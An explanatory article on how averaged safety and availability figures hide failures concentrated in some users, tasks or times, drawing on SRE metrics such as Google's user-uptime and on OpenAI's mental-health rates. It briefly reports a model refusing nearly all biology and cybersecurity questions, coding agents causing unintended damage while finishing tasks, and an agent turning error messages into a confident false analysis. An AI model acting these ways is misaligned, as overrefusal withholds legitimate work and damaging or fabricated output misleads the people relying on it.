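# How aggregate safety metrics can hide partial failures in deployed AI systems

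## What a safety average is and what it leaves out

A safety figure for a deployed AI system is usually a rate. Someone counts the bad events, such as answers that helped with a crime or wrong drug doses, and divides by a total. They might report that 0.1% of conversations were unsafe, or that 99.9% were safe. This is an aggregate metric, one number that summarises many events. The total, or denominator, may be messages, conversations, users, minutes or, for a driverless car, miles. Anthropic sums up part of its testing of the model Claude Opus 5 by reporting "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". The denominator there is a set of test messages, each asking for something harmful.

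Companies have good reason to aggregate, since nobody can read a million conversations and a single number makes it easy to compare this month with last month. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large online services, recommends aggregating for simplicity but warns that it takes care. In its example, a typical request took about 50 milliseconds to get a reply, but 5% of requests took twenty times as long. An alarm based on the average would have missed large changes in those slow requests over the course of a day. Some companies print a similar warning next to their own numbers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Issues* (2026), a notice about a fault in November, carries a standing note that availability figures are "at an aggregate level across all tiers, models and error types" and that an individual customer's experience may differ.

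### The arithmetic

Divide the traffic into slices, a slice being any subset of it: one language, one type of task, one customer. Write w for a slice's share of the traffic and r for the failure rate inside it. The overall failure rate R is then a weighted average of the slice rates:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations and 1,000 of them go badly, so the overall failure rate, R, is 0.1%. All 1,000 bad conversations could fall in a slice of 5,000, perhaps those with people who write in one minority language. The failure rate would then be 20% in that slice and zero everywhere else. Because the slice has only 0.5% of the traffic, R would still be 0.1% (0.5% × 20%).

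The formula also shows that an outsider can conclude from the published number only that a slice's failure rate is at most R divided by w, since no slice can contribute more failures than the whole. For the slice of 5,000 that limit is 20%, so the example is already the worst case. For any slice with a share of 0.1% or less, the limit is 100%, which rules out nothing. At a service with a billion conversations, an overall rate of 0.1% is therefore compatible with a slice of a million conversations in which every one fails.

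The overall failure rate can also hide changes over time. Suppose a new version of the model halves the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% everywhere except in one slice of 500 conversations, where it now fails every time. The improvement removes about 500 bad conversations, but the broken slice adds about 500, so the overall rate stays at 0.1%. The rate can even improve without any repairs, because people give up on the system. If half of the 5,000 conversations in the first example stop arriving, the bad ones drop from 1,000 to 500 and the overall rate falls by about half.

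All this holds however one divides the traffic, but the divisions that matter most for AI services are by user, by task and by time. A company that publishes one number averages over all three, and a failure can be narrow in one and wide in another. For example, a fault might affect every user for an hour, or one language community for a year.

### Whether AI failures really bunch together

The arithmetic shows only that an average can hide failures. Whether it does depends on how failures are distributed. If they were spread evenly across users and tasks, the average would describe everyone's risk quite well.

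In medicine, dangerous errors seem to cluster in a small group of questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on the same clinical questions and found that many of them picked the same bad answer to the questions in this group. All 34 got the worst question wrong, and 33 made an error that the study classes as high-risk. On several questions, the high-risk error rate averaged more than 60% across six set-ups, some of which gave the models evidence or let them search for it. A patient whose case resembles one of those questions faces a higher risk than the average, and switching to another model would hardly help.

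*SHARP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for social harms. It compares models by their average risk and by the expected harm in the worst 5% of prompts. On the second measure, which is logarithmic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.69, DeepSeek-Chat 5.73 and Mistral-Large 5.99, although models that differ this much in their worst cases could have similar averages. Both studies use test questions that researchers chose, so they show that risk is uneven but not how much real traffic falls in the high-risk areas.

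A slice can also differ from the rest by design. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, areas where its safeguards are supposed to activate. In another test, evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of long tasks for AI agents. A single refusal rate pooled from both tests would not describe either one accurately, and a biologist with a legitimate question would learn little from it.

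Machine-learning researchers call it "hidden stratification" when a model scores well overall but consistently fails a meaningful subgroup. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) complain that public leaderboards rarely report the score breakdowns that would expose it.

### Partial failure and three things it is not

A partial failure is a failure confined to some users, tasks or times while the system works for the rest. Software engineers knew of the problem long before chatbots. In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) use the term for a fault that breaks or severely slows some functions of a single running program without crashing it. They collected 100 cases from five widely used systems. In 48 of them, some function was stuck, but the program could still send its heartbeat,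 the regular signal that tells a monitor it is running. Fifteen cases were silent failures that lost or corrupted data or produced wrong results. The median time to diagnose a case was six days and five hours. Lou and colleagues drew their cases from bug reports marked critical and excluded complete crashes, so their percentages don't measure how common partial failures are relative to crashes.

A total outage is the easy case. Every slice fails, so any metric that counts the failing events jumps, and users complain within minutes.

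A low uniform failure rate is harder to distinguish from a partial failure, because both can produce the same average. If the 1,000 bad conversations in the example were spread evenly, the slice of 5,000 would contain about five of them, and chance could not plausibly raise that number to 1,000. Someone who has ten conversations should expect 0.01 bad ones under the uniform rate, but two inside the broken slice. Reducing a uniform rate means improving the model generally, whereas repairing a partial failure means finding the slice.

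Some failures are missing from a safety average because nobody measured them. Breaking the data into smaller groups does not reveal them, since they are counted as zero in every group. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an example in a personal-assistant agent, a language-model program that runs scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results. The system had 827 automatic checks. For months, 67 of them did nothing, because the software looked for their code in the wrong field of a file, found it empty, and recorded a pass. Nobody noticed until a new check still passed when it was deliberately set up to fail. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), examined 24 incidents from the same system and found that a monitor that reads the output could not have caught 16 of them. A job that never ran or a process that stopped silently leaves no text to inspect.

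### Gray failure

Systems researchers use the term gray failure for a case between partial failure and unmeasured failure. Huang and colleagues described it in a 2017 workshop paper, *Gray Failure: The Achilles Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems*. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives their definition as a partial failure with "differential observability", meaning that some parts of a system register it as healthy while others register it as failed. In practice, the provider's monitors tend to report the system as healthy while users see it failing.

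*Gray Failures* (2020), The Paper Trail's commentary on the workshop paper, describes an operator who runs test requests, or probes, from inside the data centre and sees them all succeed. Meanwhile, users outside have spent the last hour trying to get through an overwhelmed firewall. The probes work correctly but miss the fault because they don't pass through the firewall. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a program is stuck but its heartbeat still works.

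Gray failures and weighted averages hide problems in different ways, although the two often occur together. In the arithmetic above, the operator's data included all 1,000 bad conversations, but the average obscured them. In a gray failure, the data may include none of them. Requests that fail at the firewall never reach the server, so a rate computed from the server's log omits them from both the failure count and the denominator. Breaking the data down better fixes the first problem, but the second requires measuring from the user's side.

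### A failed request and a bad answer

Site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large online services running to measured targets, grew up around these problems. Google has practised it for more than twenty years, according to Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE*. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for a measured quantity, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The amount of failure the target allows is called the "error budget". A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract that attaches consequences, often a refund, to missing the target. Google suggests telling the two apart by asking what happens when the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, it is an SLO.

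These targets normally count failed requests. When a program asks a web server for something, the reply includes a status code, and a code such as 500 means that the server failed. Dividing the number of replies with such codes by the total number of replies gives an error rate that is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute. It doesn't measure whether the content of a reply was right. According to Google's chapter, correctness matters in every system but is "usually not an SRE responsibility", because it tends to depend on the data rather than the infrastructure.

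That division of labour suits a photo archive better than a chatbot. When a language model gives a dangerous drug dose, or helps someone it should have refused, it still returns a well-formed reply with a status code for success. Ordinary monitoring therefore records the bad answer as a success, which slightly lowers the reported error rate.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the serious incidents it studied in depth, 14.5% were "invalid inference", in which the model ran and the service returned a bad result without an error. About a quarter of those came from content filters that either let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests. The paper reproduces one monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail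 within an hour, but gibberish returned without an error code doesn't count as a failure. Because the monitor averages over all calls, a slice with 3% of them could also fail completely without setting off the alarm, provided the rest succeeded.

People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of that gap is probably because the AI services were new, with nearly half still in development or preview, and monitoring may well have improved since early 2024. But Chen and colleagues also note that users often found the invalid inferences. This is to be expected when monitors count errors, because an invalid inference does not produce one.

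In an odder case that Wu found, a malformed character in some scraped text broke a request, and the resulting error messages ended up in a store meant to hold news for the next program. The language model at the end of the chain wrote them up as a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to its owner as a routine digest. Every test passed. Wu calls such cases "fail-plausible" because the fault produces a fluent answer. By Wu's rough count, a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the system's silent failures. This figure comes from one system, described by the person who runs it, and excludes failures that the tests caught early, so it is best taken as a sign of where to look.

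An AI agent that takes actions can complete its task correctly and still cause harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for what it calls harmful success, in which a coding agent finishes a harmless task but does unintended damage along the way. It reports that leading agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average but did so safely in only 37.0%. Because the benchmark is designed to provoke this kind of damage, the 37.0% figure doesn't estimate how often agents work safely in everyday use, but it does show how far completion and safety rates can differ on the same runs.

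A company also can't rely on complaints to find these failures. Unlike a user who gets an error message, one who gets a plausible wrong answer may act on it and never find out it was wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that people stop checking a system that is right often enough. They offer no measurement of this effect, but if they are right, the users who trust a system most will report the fewest of its errors.

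Counting bad answers requires a judge, either a human reviewer or, more often, another model that flags unsafe conversations. The judge makes mistakes too, and it may make more of them in some slices than in others. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations in one slice were bad. If that slice is a language the judge reads poorly, the judge might catch only one in ten of them. With no false alarms, the company would then report 100 bad conversations in a million, or 0.01%. An analyst who broke that figure down by language would find a failure rate of 2% in the slice, when the true rate is 20%.

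## How engineers measure availability

Engineers define availability as good service divided by total service demanded. Like a safety rate, this ratio depends on what people decide to count as good service and whether they count it in minutes, requests or users.

*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) criticizes each of the usual availability metrics and proposes a new one. The paper comes from Google and concerns G Suite, the company's package of office services, which includes Gmail and Google Drive and is now called Google Workspace.

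"Meaningful Availability" sets out three criteria for an availability metric. The metric should be meaningful, which means that it captures what users experience. It should be proportional, so that an outage twice as bad for users lowers the metric by twice as much. It should also be actionable, so that the people who run the system can use it to learn why availability was low.

### Counting minutes

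Incident-ratio is the number of minutes without a declared incident divided by the total number of minutes. It suits a system that is either fully up or fully down, but G Suite is almost never either. Its designers spread the data over many machines and keep copies, so a fault rarely affects everyone. But among hundreds of millions of users, someone is always having trouble, and Google isn't always the cause. Hauer and colleagues traced one user's Gmail outage to third-party apps the user had authorized, which together were flooding the account with enormous requests.

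Incident-ratio requires a person to decide which problems count as incidents, and it then weights every incident minute equally. A minute in which 10% of requests fail counts as much as one in which they all fail, and a minute in the middle of the night counts as much as one at the busiest time of day. Incident-ratio is therefore not proportional. By the paper's standard it is not meaningful either, because it depends on that person's judgement.

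Microsoft (2025) corrects part of this in the contract for its online services. For email and several other products, it multiplies the length of each incident by the number of users affected, and compares the result with the total minutes of all users. An outage that reaches half the users counts half as much as one of the same length that reaches everyone. The figure still depends on when Microsoft declares an incident and whom it counts as affected. Petri, a website for IT administrators, complained about both after Microsoft published its figures for spring 2017. The contract of that time used the phrase "number of users" 38 times without explaining how to count affected users, and Microsoft started timing an incident only after accepting that it was real.

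Engineers can use a threshold instead of human judgement to decide when a system is down. The G Suite contract that Hauer and colleagues examined defined downtime as a period with "more than a five percent user error rate". The 5% cutoff is arbitrary, and the definition treats all error rates on the same side of it alike. A system with 5% errors counts as up, just like one with 0.0001%, and a system with 5.1% counts as down, just like one with 99%. A fault that keeps the error rate at 4% for a month therefore causes no downtime under this definition.

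Google (2025) kept the 5% rule in its Workspace contract, five years after the paper appeared. The contract applies the rule to each customer's domain separately, so a small firm that loses all service can claim a credit even if the worldwide figure barely changes. But in a company of 10,000 people, a few hundred could go without service all month, and this might not count as downtime under the contract.

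Google's contracts for AI services also use thresholds. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, which covers requests for generated content, also sets the threshold at 5%. *Agent Search on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI Search)*, Google Cloud's contract for a commerce search tool, sets it at 10% and doesn't count stretches shorter than ten consecutive minutes. Under the ten-minute rule, a total outage of nine minutes in every hour, or more than three and a half hours a day, would count as no downtime.

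### Counting requests

Success-ratio is the number of successful requests divided by all requests. It needs no threshold, falls a little with every extra failure, and is easy to compute, which is why Gmail reported it before the paper. It would describe a service accurately if failures struck requests at random. In practice it is less accurate because some users are far more active than others, and because people and programs change their behaviour when a service breaks.

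Suppose a service has 100 users. Ninety-nine make 10 requests each, and the last, perhaps a program that checks a mailbox all day, makes 1,610, for a total of 2,600. If a fault cuts off 20 of the light users, their 200 requests fail and the other 2,400 succeed. Success-ratio is then 92.3%, although a fifth of the users had every request fail. If the fault cuts off only the program, success-ratio drops to 38% while the other 99 users have no trouble.

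How users and their software respond to failures can change the figure just as much. Suppose each of the 20 people gives up after one failed attempt. Only 20 requests out of 2,420 fail, and success-ratio rises to 99.2% for the same outage. Software often retries instead. If their apps attempt every request ten times, 2,000 requests out of 4,400 fail and success-ratio drops to 54.5%. Google Cloud's *Gemini Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* limits the effect of retries by excluding repeated identical requests from the error rate unless the client follows set rules for backing off between attempts.

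Another remedy is to compute an error rate for each short interval and then average those rates, so that a burst of retries in one minute counts no more than any other minute. According to Hauer and colleagues, Amazon does this with five-minute intervals. Microsoft uses one-minute intervals for the AI models it hosts for customers, but its contract sets the error rate of a minute without requests at 0%. If a customer uses a model only from nine to ten each morning and every request fails for 30 days, the average error rate is 4.2%, because the failed hour is one of 24. The customer's official uptime for the month is 95.8%, even though the service never worked when the customer used it. That uptime is low enough to earn a 25% credit.

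Probes, the automatic test requests in the firewall example, avoid both biases because they send requests at a steady rate. They work well for a network that only passes packets along. But an office package has hundreds of kinds of operation, and searching a few documents is a different task from searching millions. Hauer and colleagues report that years of effort had not produced probes that fully represent real use. In a Gmail outage they describe, the part of the system that serves attachments failed while most other operations kept working. A probe that opened a message without an attachment would probably have succeeded throughout.

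All these metrics fail the third test because each yields one number for a month or a quarter. They can't distinguish a ten-second failure at the start of every hour from a six-hour failure at peak time once a quarter. After a ten-second failure, users or their software try again and carry on, but a six-hour failure makes people lose most of a working day.

### User-uptime

Hauer and colleagues use each person's own requests as the probes. If a request succeeds, the system is up for that user, and if it fails, the system is down for that user. User-uptime adds up the minutes:

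user-uptime = Σ uptime(u) / Σ [uptime(u) + downtime(u)]

Both sums run over all users u. The unit is time, as in incident-ratio, but no one has to declare an incident or set a threshold for the share of users affected.

The formula uses durations, but requests happen at single moments, so the system counts as up for a user from a successful request until the next failed one, and down from a failed request until the next successful one. If two requests are further apart than a cutoff, the time between them counts as inactive and is left out of the calculation. Hauer and colleagues set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of the gaps between a user's requests, which is 30 minutes for Gmail. Without a cutoff, a user's last request before a two-week holiday would determine whether those two weeks counted as uptime or downtime. They would usually count as uptime, because people whose request fails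 tend to retry until it works.

Suppose someone opens an email at 9:00. Requests at 9:10, 9:11, 9:12 and 9:13 fail, then requests at 9:20, 9:30 and 11:00 succeed. For this user, the system was up from 9:00 to 9:10, down from 9:10 to 9:20, and up again from 9:20 to 9:30. The hour and a half after 9:30 counts as inactive and is excluded, so the system was up for 20 of 30 minutes, or 67%. The success ratio over the same eight requests is 50%. If the user's software had retried every ten seconds, the success ratio would be lower, but the 67% would not change.

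One could also let each request decide the system's state for the time before it, or split every gap between requests in half. In the example, these alternatives give 57% and 62%. Hauer and colleagues expect the choice to make little difference when the system goes up or down at random moments between requests, but more when software retries aggressively. They let each request decide the state for the time after it because this rule is simple and matches how a user would describe the system.

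User-uptime was tested in a simulation of an hour of requests from 10,000 users with a 15-minute total outage, so true availability was known to be 75%. Over many runs, success-ratio and user-uptime both centred near 75%, but user-uptime varied much less. When the simulated users retried failed requests, success-ratio fell below the true value, while user-uptime stayed close to it.

In the example of the 100 users, user-uptime is 80% if everyone is active for the same length of time, which reflects the fifth of users who were cut off. The paper describes the metric as "weighing each user equally", but the formula weighs minutes, so users who are active for longer count for more. If the program runs around the clock and each of the 99 people is active for half an hour, the total is 4,410 minutes. The 20 users who were cut off lost 600 of those minutes, so user-uptime is 86.4%. The program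 now counts as much as 48 people rather than 161, which reduces the bias towards heavy users but does not remove it.

The cutoff can also miss downtime for people who give up. Someone who tries once, fails and comes back three hours later adds no downtime, because the three hours count as inactive. Hauer and colleagues tried multiples of the 30-minute cutoff for Gmail and found that availability hardly changed, so the effect on Gmail's overall figure is probably small. Email programs keep contacting the server even after their users give up. The effect could be larger for a service that people visit only when they have a question, such as a chatbot.

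### What Google found in its own traffic

The 100-user example is less exaggerated than it may seem. Hauer and colleagues investigated a steady gap between success-ratio and user-uptime in one large user base. They found that 99% of active users had each made fewer than 100 requests over the period, while the other 1% had made 62% of all requests. When they computed availability separately for the two groups, the overall success-ratio was close to that of the most active 1%.

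In another case, the distortion made the service look worse than it was. A customer with more than 100,000 Gmail users had a much lower success-ratio than everyone else. A few of its users had turned on an outside app that copied their mailboxes. The app failed on large mailboxes and kept retrying without lengthening the pause between attempts. The failures lowered the customer's success-ratio, although only a handful of people had the problem and even they could still read their email. User-uptime showed no such drop. Google solved the problem by talking to the company that made the app.

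The size of a dip in availability can also mislead. In one outage, both metrics fell to about 97% at 12:10 and recovered over the next hour. Those percentages could mean that 3% of users couldn't work for that hour, or that everyone met an occasional error and automatic retries hid most of them. The total of lost minutes, which is calculated as part of user-uptime, was large, so the team concluded that some users had suffered a serious outage that retries had not masked.

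Success-ratio is still useful despite these problems. In one 30-day period, Google Drive's availability dropped on day 4, got worse, levelled off on day 18 and recovered on day 26. Either metric on its own suggested one long fault. When the two were plotted together, the curves separated on day 18, and engineers discovered that an attempted repair of the first fault had introduced a second. The new fault changed how client software behaved, which affected the two metrics differently. If the engineers had dropped success-ratio as the inferior measure, they would have had less reason to look for the second fault.

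### The worst window of every length

User-uptime is meant to pass the first two tests. To pass the third, the paper computes it over many lengths of time at once and calls the result windowed user-uptime. Choose a window length, say one hour. Compute availability for every one-hour window in the month and keep the lowest value. Then do the same for other lengths, from one minute up to the whole month. With w for the length, the paper calls this lowest value MCR(w), for minimal cumulative ratio:

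MCR(w) = the lowest availability of any window of length w in the period

The idea came from a measure of how much programs slow down while they clear unused memory, where an average over a long period can also hide a bad pause.

Compare two services over 30 days, assuming that people use both equally at all hours. One fails completely for four hours and otherwise works perfectly. The other has a steady error rate of 0.56%. Four hours out of 720 is also 0.56%, so both have a monthly availability of 99.44%. Their worst windows are very different:

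| Window length | Worst window with one 4-hour outage | Worst window with steady errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 99.44% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 99.44% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 99.44% |
| 1 day | 83.3% | 99.44% |
| 1 week | 97.6% | 99.44% |
| 30 days | 99.44% | 99.44% |

On a graph, the first service's line stays at the bottom for windows of up to four hours and then climbs. The bend, or knee, shows how long the worst episode lasted. The second service's line is flat. The software also stores when each worst window started, so engineers can go straight to those four hours.

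The table's values never fall as the window gets longer, and a short proof shows why. Cut a long window into k shorter ones of equal length, without gaps or overlaps. Write uᵢ for the uptime in the i-th short window and tᵢ for its uptime and downtime together. The availability A of the long window is then

A = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ)

Suppose every short window had a higher availability than A, so that uᵢ > A·tᵢ for each i. Adding up these inequalities would give u₁ + … + uₖ > A·(t₁ + … + tₖ). But by the definition of A, the two sides are equal. So at least one short window must have an availability of A or lower. Now take the long window to be the worst of its length. It contains a short window that is at least as bad, and the worst short window of the month can't be any better than that one. Hence

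MCR(w) ≤ MCR(kw) for every whole number k.

A service's worst minute is never better than its worst hour, nor its worst hour better than its worst day. This ordering is guaranteed only when the longer window is a whole multiple of the shorter one. Suppose a service fails in the first and third minutes of an hour and works in all the others. Its worst two-minute window contains one minute of failure, for an availability of 50%, while its worst three-minute window contains two, for an availability of 33%. Hauer and colleagues prove a limit to this anomaly. If w′ is longer than kw, then MCR(w′), the worst availability over any window of length w′, is at least k/(k+1) times MCR(w). In the example k = 1, so the three-minute availability must be at least 25%. They also suggest avoiding the problem by using window lengths that are powers of two.

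The paper's best illustration compares Google Drive with Hangouts, which was then Google's chat service. The two had the same availability over one month. The curve for Hangouts had a knee at four hours, so a single episode had lowered its availability, and a month without such an episode would look better. The curve for Drive had no pronounced knee because its downtime came from many short failures, which would recur every month until someone fixed the cause. The paper gives the shared monthly figure as 99.972%, but this is not Google's actual availability. The real values are confidential, so the paper shifts and rescales all the production curves while preserving their shapes.

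The curve gives the length and date of an outage but not its cause. A commenter on *Meaningful availability* (2020), a blog post about the paper, objected that the graph seemed to give too little information for diagnosing root causes. The paper's remedy is separate counts by type of operation or by customer organisation, so that engineers can see which ones the outage affected.

### The cost, and who decides what counts

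Windowed user-uptime requires a log of individual operations, each with its time, its outcome and a key that links it to the user's other operations. Storage can then be modest, because the overall curve requires only the total up and down minutes for each minute of the month. Every further breakdown needs its own set of totals. Google took about a year to introduce the metric across G Suite. It spent some of that time converting logs from different products to a common format, but most of it deciding which operations to include and whether a user could notice when they failed.

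These decisions matter because failures in operations left out of the measurement can't lower the availability figure. Hauer and colleagues tried to be strict, counting any fault a user might notice as a failure, even a late notification of a new email. Contracts tend to be more lenient. Slack's *Service Level Agreements (Archived)* (2024) exclude slowness in individual features of the workplace chat service, such as search and file uploads, from downtime, so a search that takes a minute doesn't count.

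*User Uptime in Practice* (Mukherji, 2021) describes the same difficulty at Pinterest, which had been using success-ratio as a proxy for service quality. Pinterest first computed user-uptime from server data alone, then began adding failures on the user's side, such as app crashes and web pages that didn't display, which turned out to cause most of the downtime. Google's published curves leave out problems with users' devices and mobile networks, so they may omit much of what people experience. User-uptime computed from server logs would also miss the firewall fault described earlier, because the blocked users would look inactive.

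Pinterest's user-uptime report came out a day late, the app sent its crash logs only after the user restarted it, and staff corrected the figures by hand before showing them to a wider audience. Mukherji concluded that Pinterest could not yet remove manual intervention altogether. Pinterest still found user-uptime critical for understanding how outages affected people, and used it together with success-ratio, as the Drive team did.

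Uptime, however carefully measured, covers only part of what customers need. In *Stability is not Downtime*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted the support tickets about the stability of Alibaba Cloud's rental servers. They found that 27% concerned unavailable servers, 44% concerned poor performance, and 29% concerned the controls customers use to start, stop or change their servers. These shares don't measure harm, since tickets record only what customers choose to report, but they suggest that downtime figures miss most of the complaints. On January 7, 2025, customers in the Shanghai region could not buy or modify servers. The company's downtime figures did not reflect the incident because servers already running were unaffected.

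Alibaba Cloud now computes three indicators, one for each kind of problem. For performance and control problems, it weights each minute by severity, using experts' ratings and the number of customer tickets such events generated over the previous year. This makes the measure broader but more reliant on judgement, and it still depends on its sensors. When a component of the performance indicator began to improve, engineers first credited a better method of assigning work to machines. A few days later the value was implausibly low, because the module that measured power consumption had broken and was reporting zero. Wang and colleagues report that the company has since examined sudden improvements as closely as sudden declines.

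### Still a mean over users

User-uptime is an average across people, however good the logs are. Google's *What we learned from 1 million businesses in the cloud* (2008) already reported "average uptime per user" for Gmail, and put downtime at 10 to 15 minutes a month. In the same post, Google apologised to a very small number of people who had lost service for minutes or hours. The average would also be about ten minutes if one user in a thousand lost service for a whole week and nobody else lost any.

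Petri made the same point about Microsoft's availability figure of 99.97% for Office 365 in the second quarter of 2017. That averaged 39 minutes of downtime per user, but some users had none and some customers might have had "a horrible quarter". Petri called a single worldwide figure meaningless for a service of that size and suggested that Microsoft send each customer its own. Averages can also affect refunds. Slack's *Service Level Agreements (Archived)* (2015) based them on downtime averaged over all its customers. Slack warned that when a fault hit only a few workspaces, "the downtime will average to a lower number", and those customers might receive less than they expected. After a large outage, even customers who hadn't noticed it would receive credits.

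Measuring availability over different time windows does not show whether failures fall on the same users, because windows separate failures by time and not by person. Suppose a fault locks out the same 0.5% of users for a whole month, and they keep trying, so they are active as long as everyone else. User-uptime is 99.5% in the worst minute, the worst day and the whole month. A steady 0.5% error rate spread over all users gives the same figures. Separate counts by organisation or type of operation would reveal the difference only if the affected users had one of these in common. If the locked-out users stop trying after the first week, their time no longer counts as active, and measured availability for the remaining three weeks is 100%.

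## Averages across users

Like user-uptime, a chatbot's safety figure can hide whether failures repeatedly affect the same people. The figure also depends on whether the company counts messages, conversations or people, and that choice alone can change the published rate fifty-fold.

Suppose 20,000 people use a chatbot in one week. They have 100,000 conversations and receive a million answers, 200 of them dangerous. Those 200 answers could fall in several ways:

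| Who gets the 200 dangerous answers | Share of answers | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, one each | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 people, 20 each, all in separate conversations | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10 people, 20 each, all in one long conversation | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The share of answers is the same in every row, so it doesn't show whether the fault reached 200 people or ten. The share of conversations is lowest in the last row, although each of the ten people in that row got twenty dangerous answers in a single conversation. The share of users shows how far the fault spread, but someone with one dangerous answer counts the same as someone with twenty.

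### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published two of these rates side by side in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people who use ChatGPT show signs of serious distress:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
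| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI describes conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare", and they are as a share of traffic, but they still involve many people. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* calculates that 0.07% of that total is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The emotional attachment figure is also 1.2 million. Adding the three would count some people twice, because one person can show more than one sign.

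By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The same shares would now amount to at least 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but the shares may have changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates could change materially, partly because small differences in detection greatly affect estimates of such rare events.

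With both rates, one can estimate how many flagged messages a flagged person sends. Let m be the number of messages the average user sends in a week. For psychosis or mania, the average flagged person sends

(0.01% ÷ 0.07%) × m = m/7

flagged messages. If m were 28, that would be four messages a week. For emotional attachment the result is m/5.

This calculation doesn't work for suicide because the message rate includes implicit hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan, while the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%.

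Such distinctions tend to get lost when others report the figures. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which OpenAI gave only for psychosis and mania. The Daily Aus at one point describes the 1.2 million as people who talk to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation, a broader group than OpenAI counted.

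A weekly share also doesn't show how many people the problem affects over a longer period. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning or intent every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million. If they were different people every week, it would be about 62 million. In the first case, a small group would need sustained help, while in the second, the system would need to respond well to people who may never use it in that state again.

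### How often the model answers badly

All these rates describe what users write. They don't measure how often ChatGPT fails, because someone in a crisis may get a good answer every time. Measuring failure requires the share of these messages that the model answers badly, but for live traffic OpenAI published only how much that share had fallen. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, responses that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines were 65% less common than with the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025. They also fell by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

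A 65% reduction could mean a drop from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant answer a week, 84,000 would still get an inadequate answer in the first case and 4,200 in the second. An inadequate answer isn't necessarily dangerous, since OpenAI counts any answer that doesn't fully comply as inadequate.

OpenAI published absolute rates for its tests. The new model complied in 92% of test conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 91% of those about suicide and self-harm, and 97% of those about emotional reliance. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 9% failure rate in the suicide and self-harm tests therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad answer each week.

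The size of the improvement also differs between the tests and live traffic. In the severe-symptoms test, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in live traffic. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% in the test and about 80% in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, they were 61% in the test and 65% in live traffic. Someone with only the test results would have overestimated the progress in two of the three areas.

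OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model. They found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, depending on the area. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a full count of bad answers would depend a good deal on which clinicians judged them.

Newer work also consists mostly of tests. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI built with more than 80 mental health experts, extends testing beyond emergencies to everyday conversations about stress and relationships. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Transluce found that newer models respond much better when a crisis is obvious but still sometimes struggle with role-play and creative writing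 about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. The results are good evidence of improvement and of remaining weaknesses, but they can't establish the failure rate in live traffic, which depends on how often real people make each kind of request.

### A few people or many

The average number of flagged messages per flagged person can hide the same kind of concentration, since a few people may send hundreds while most send one.

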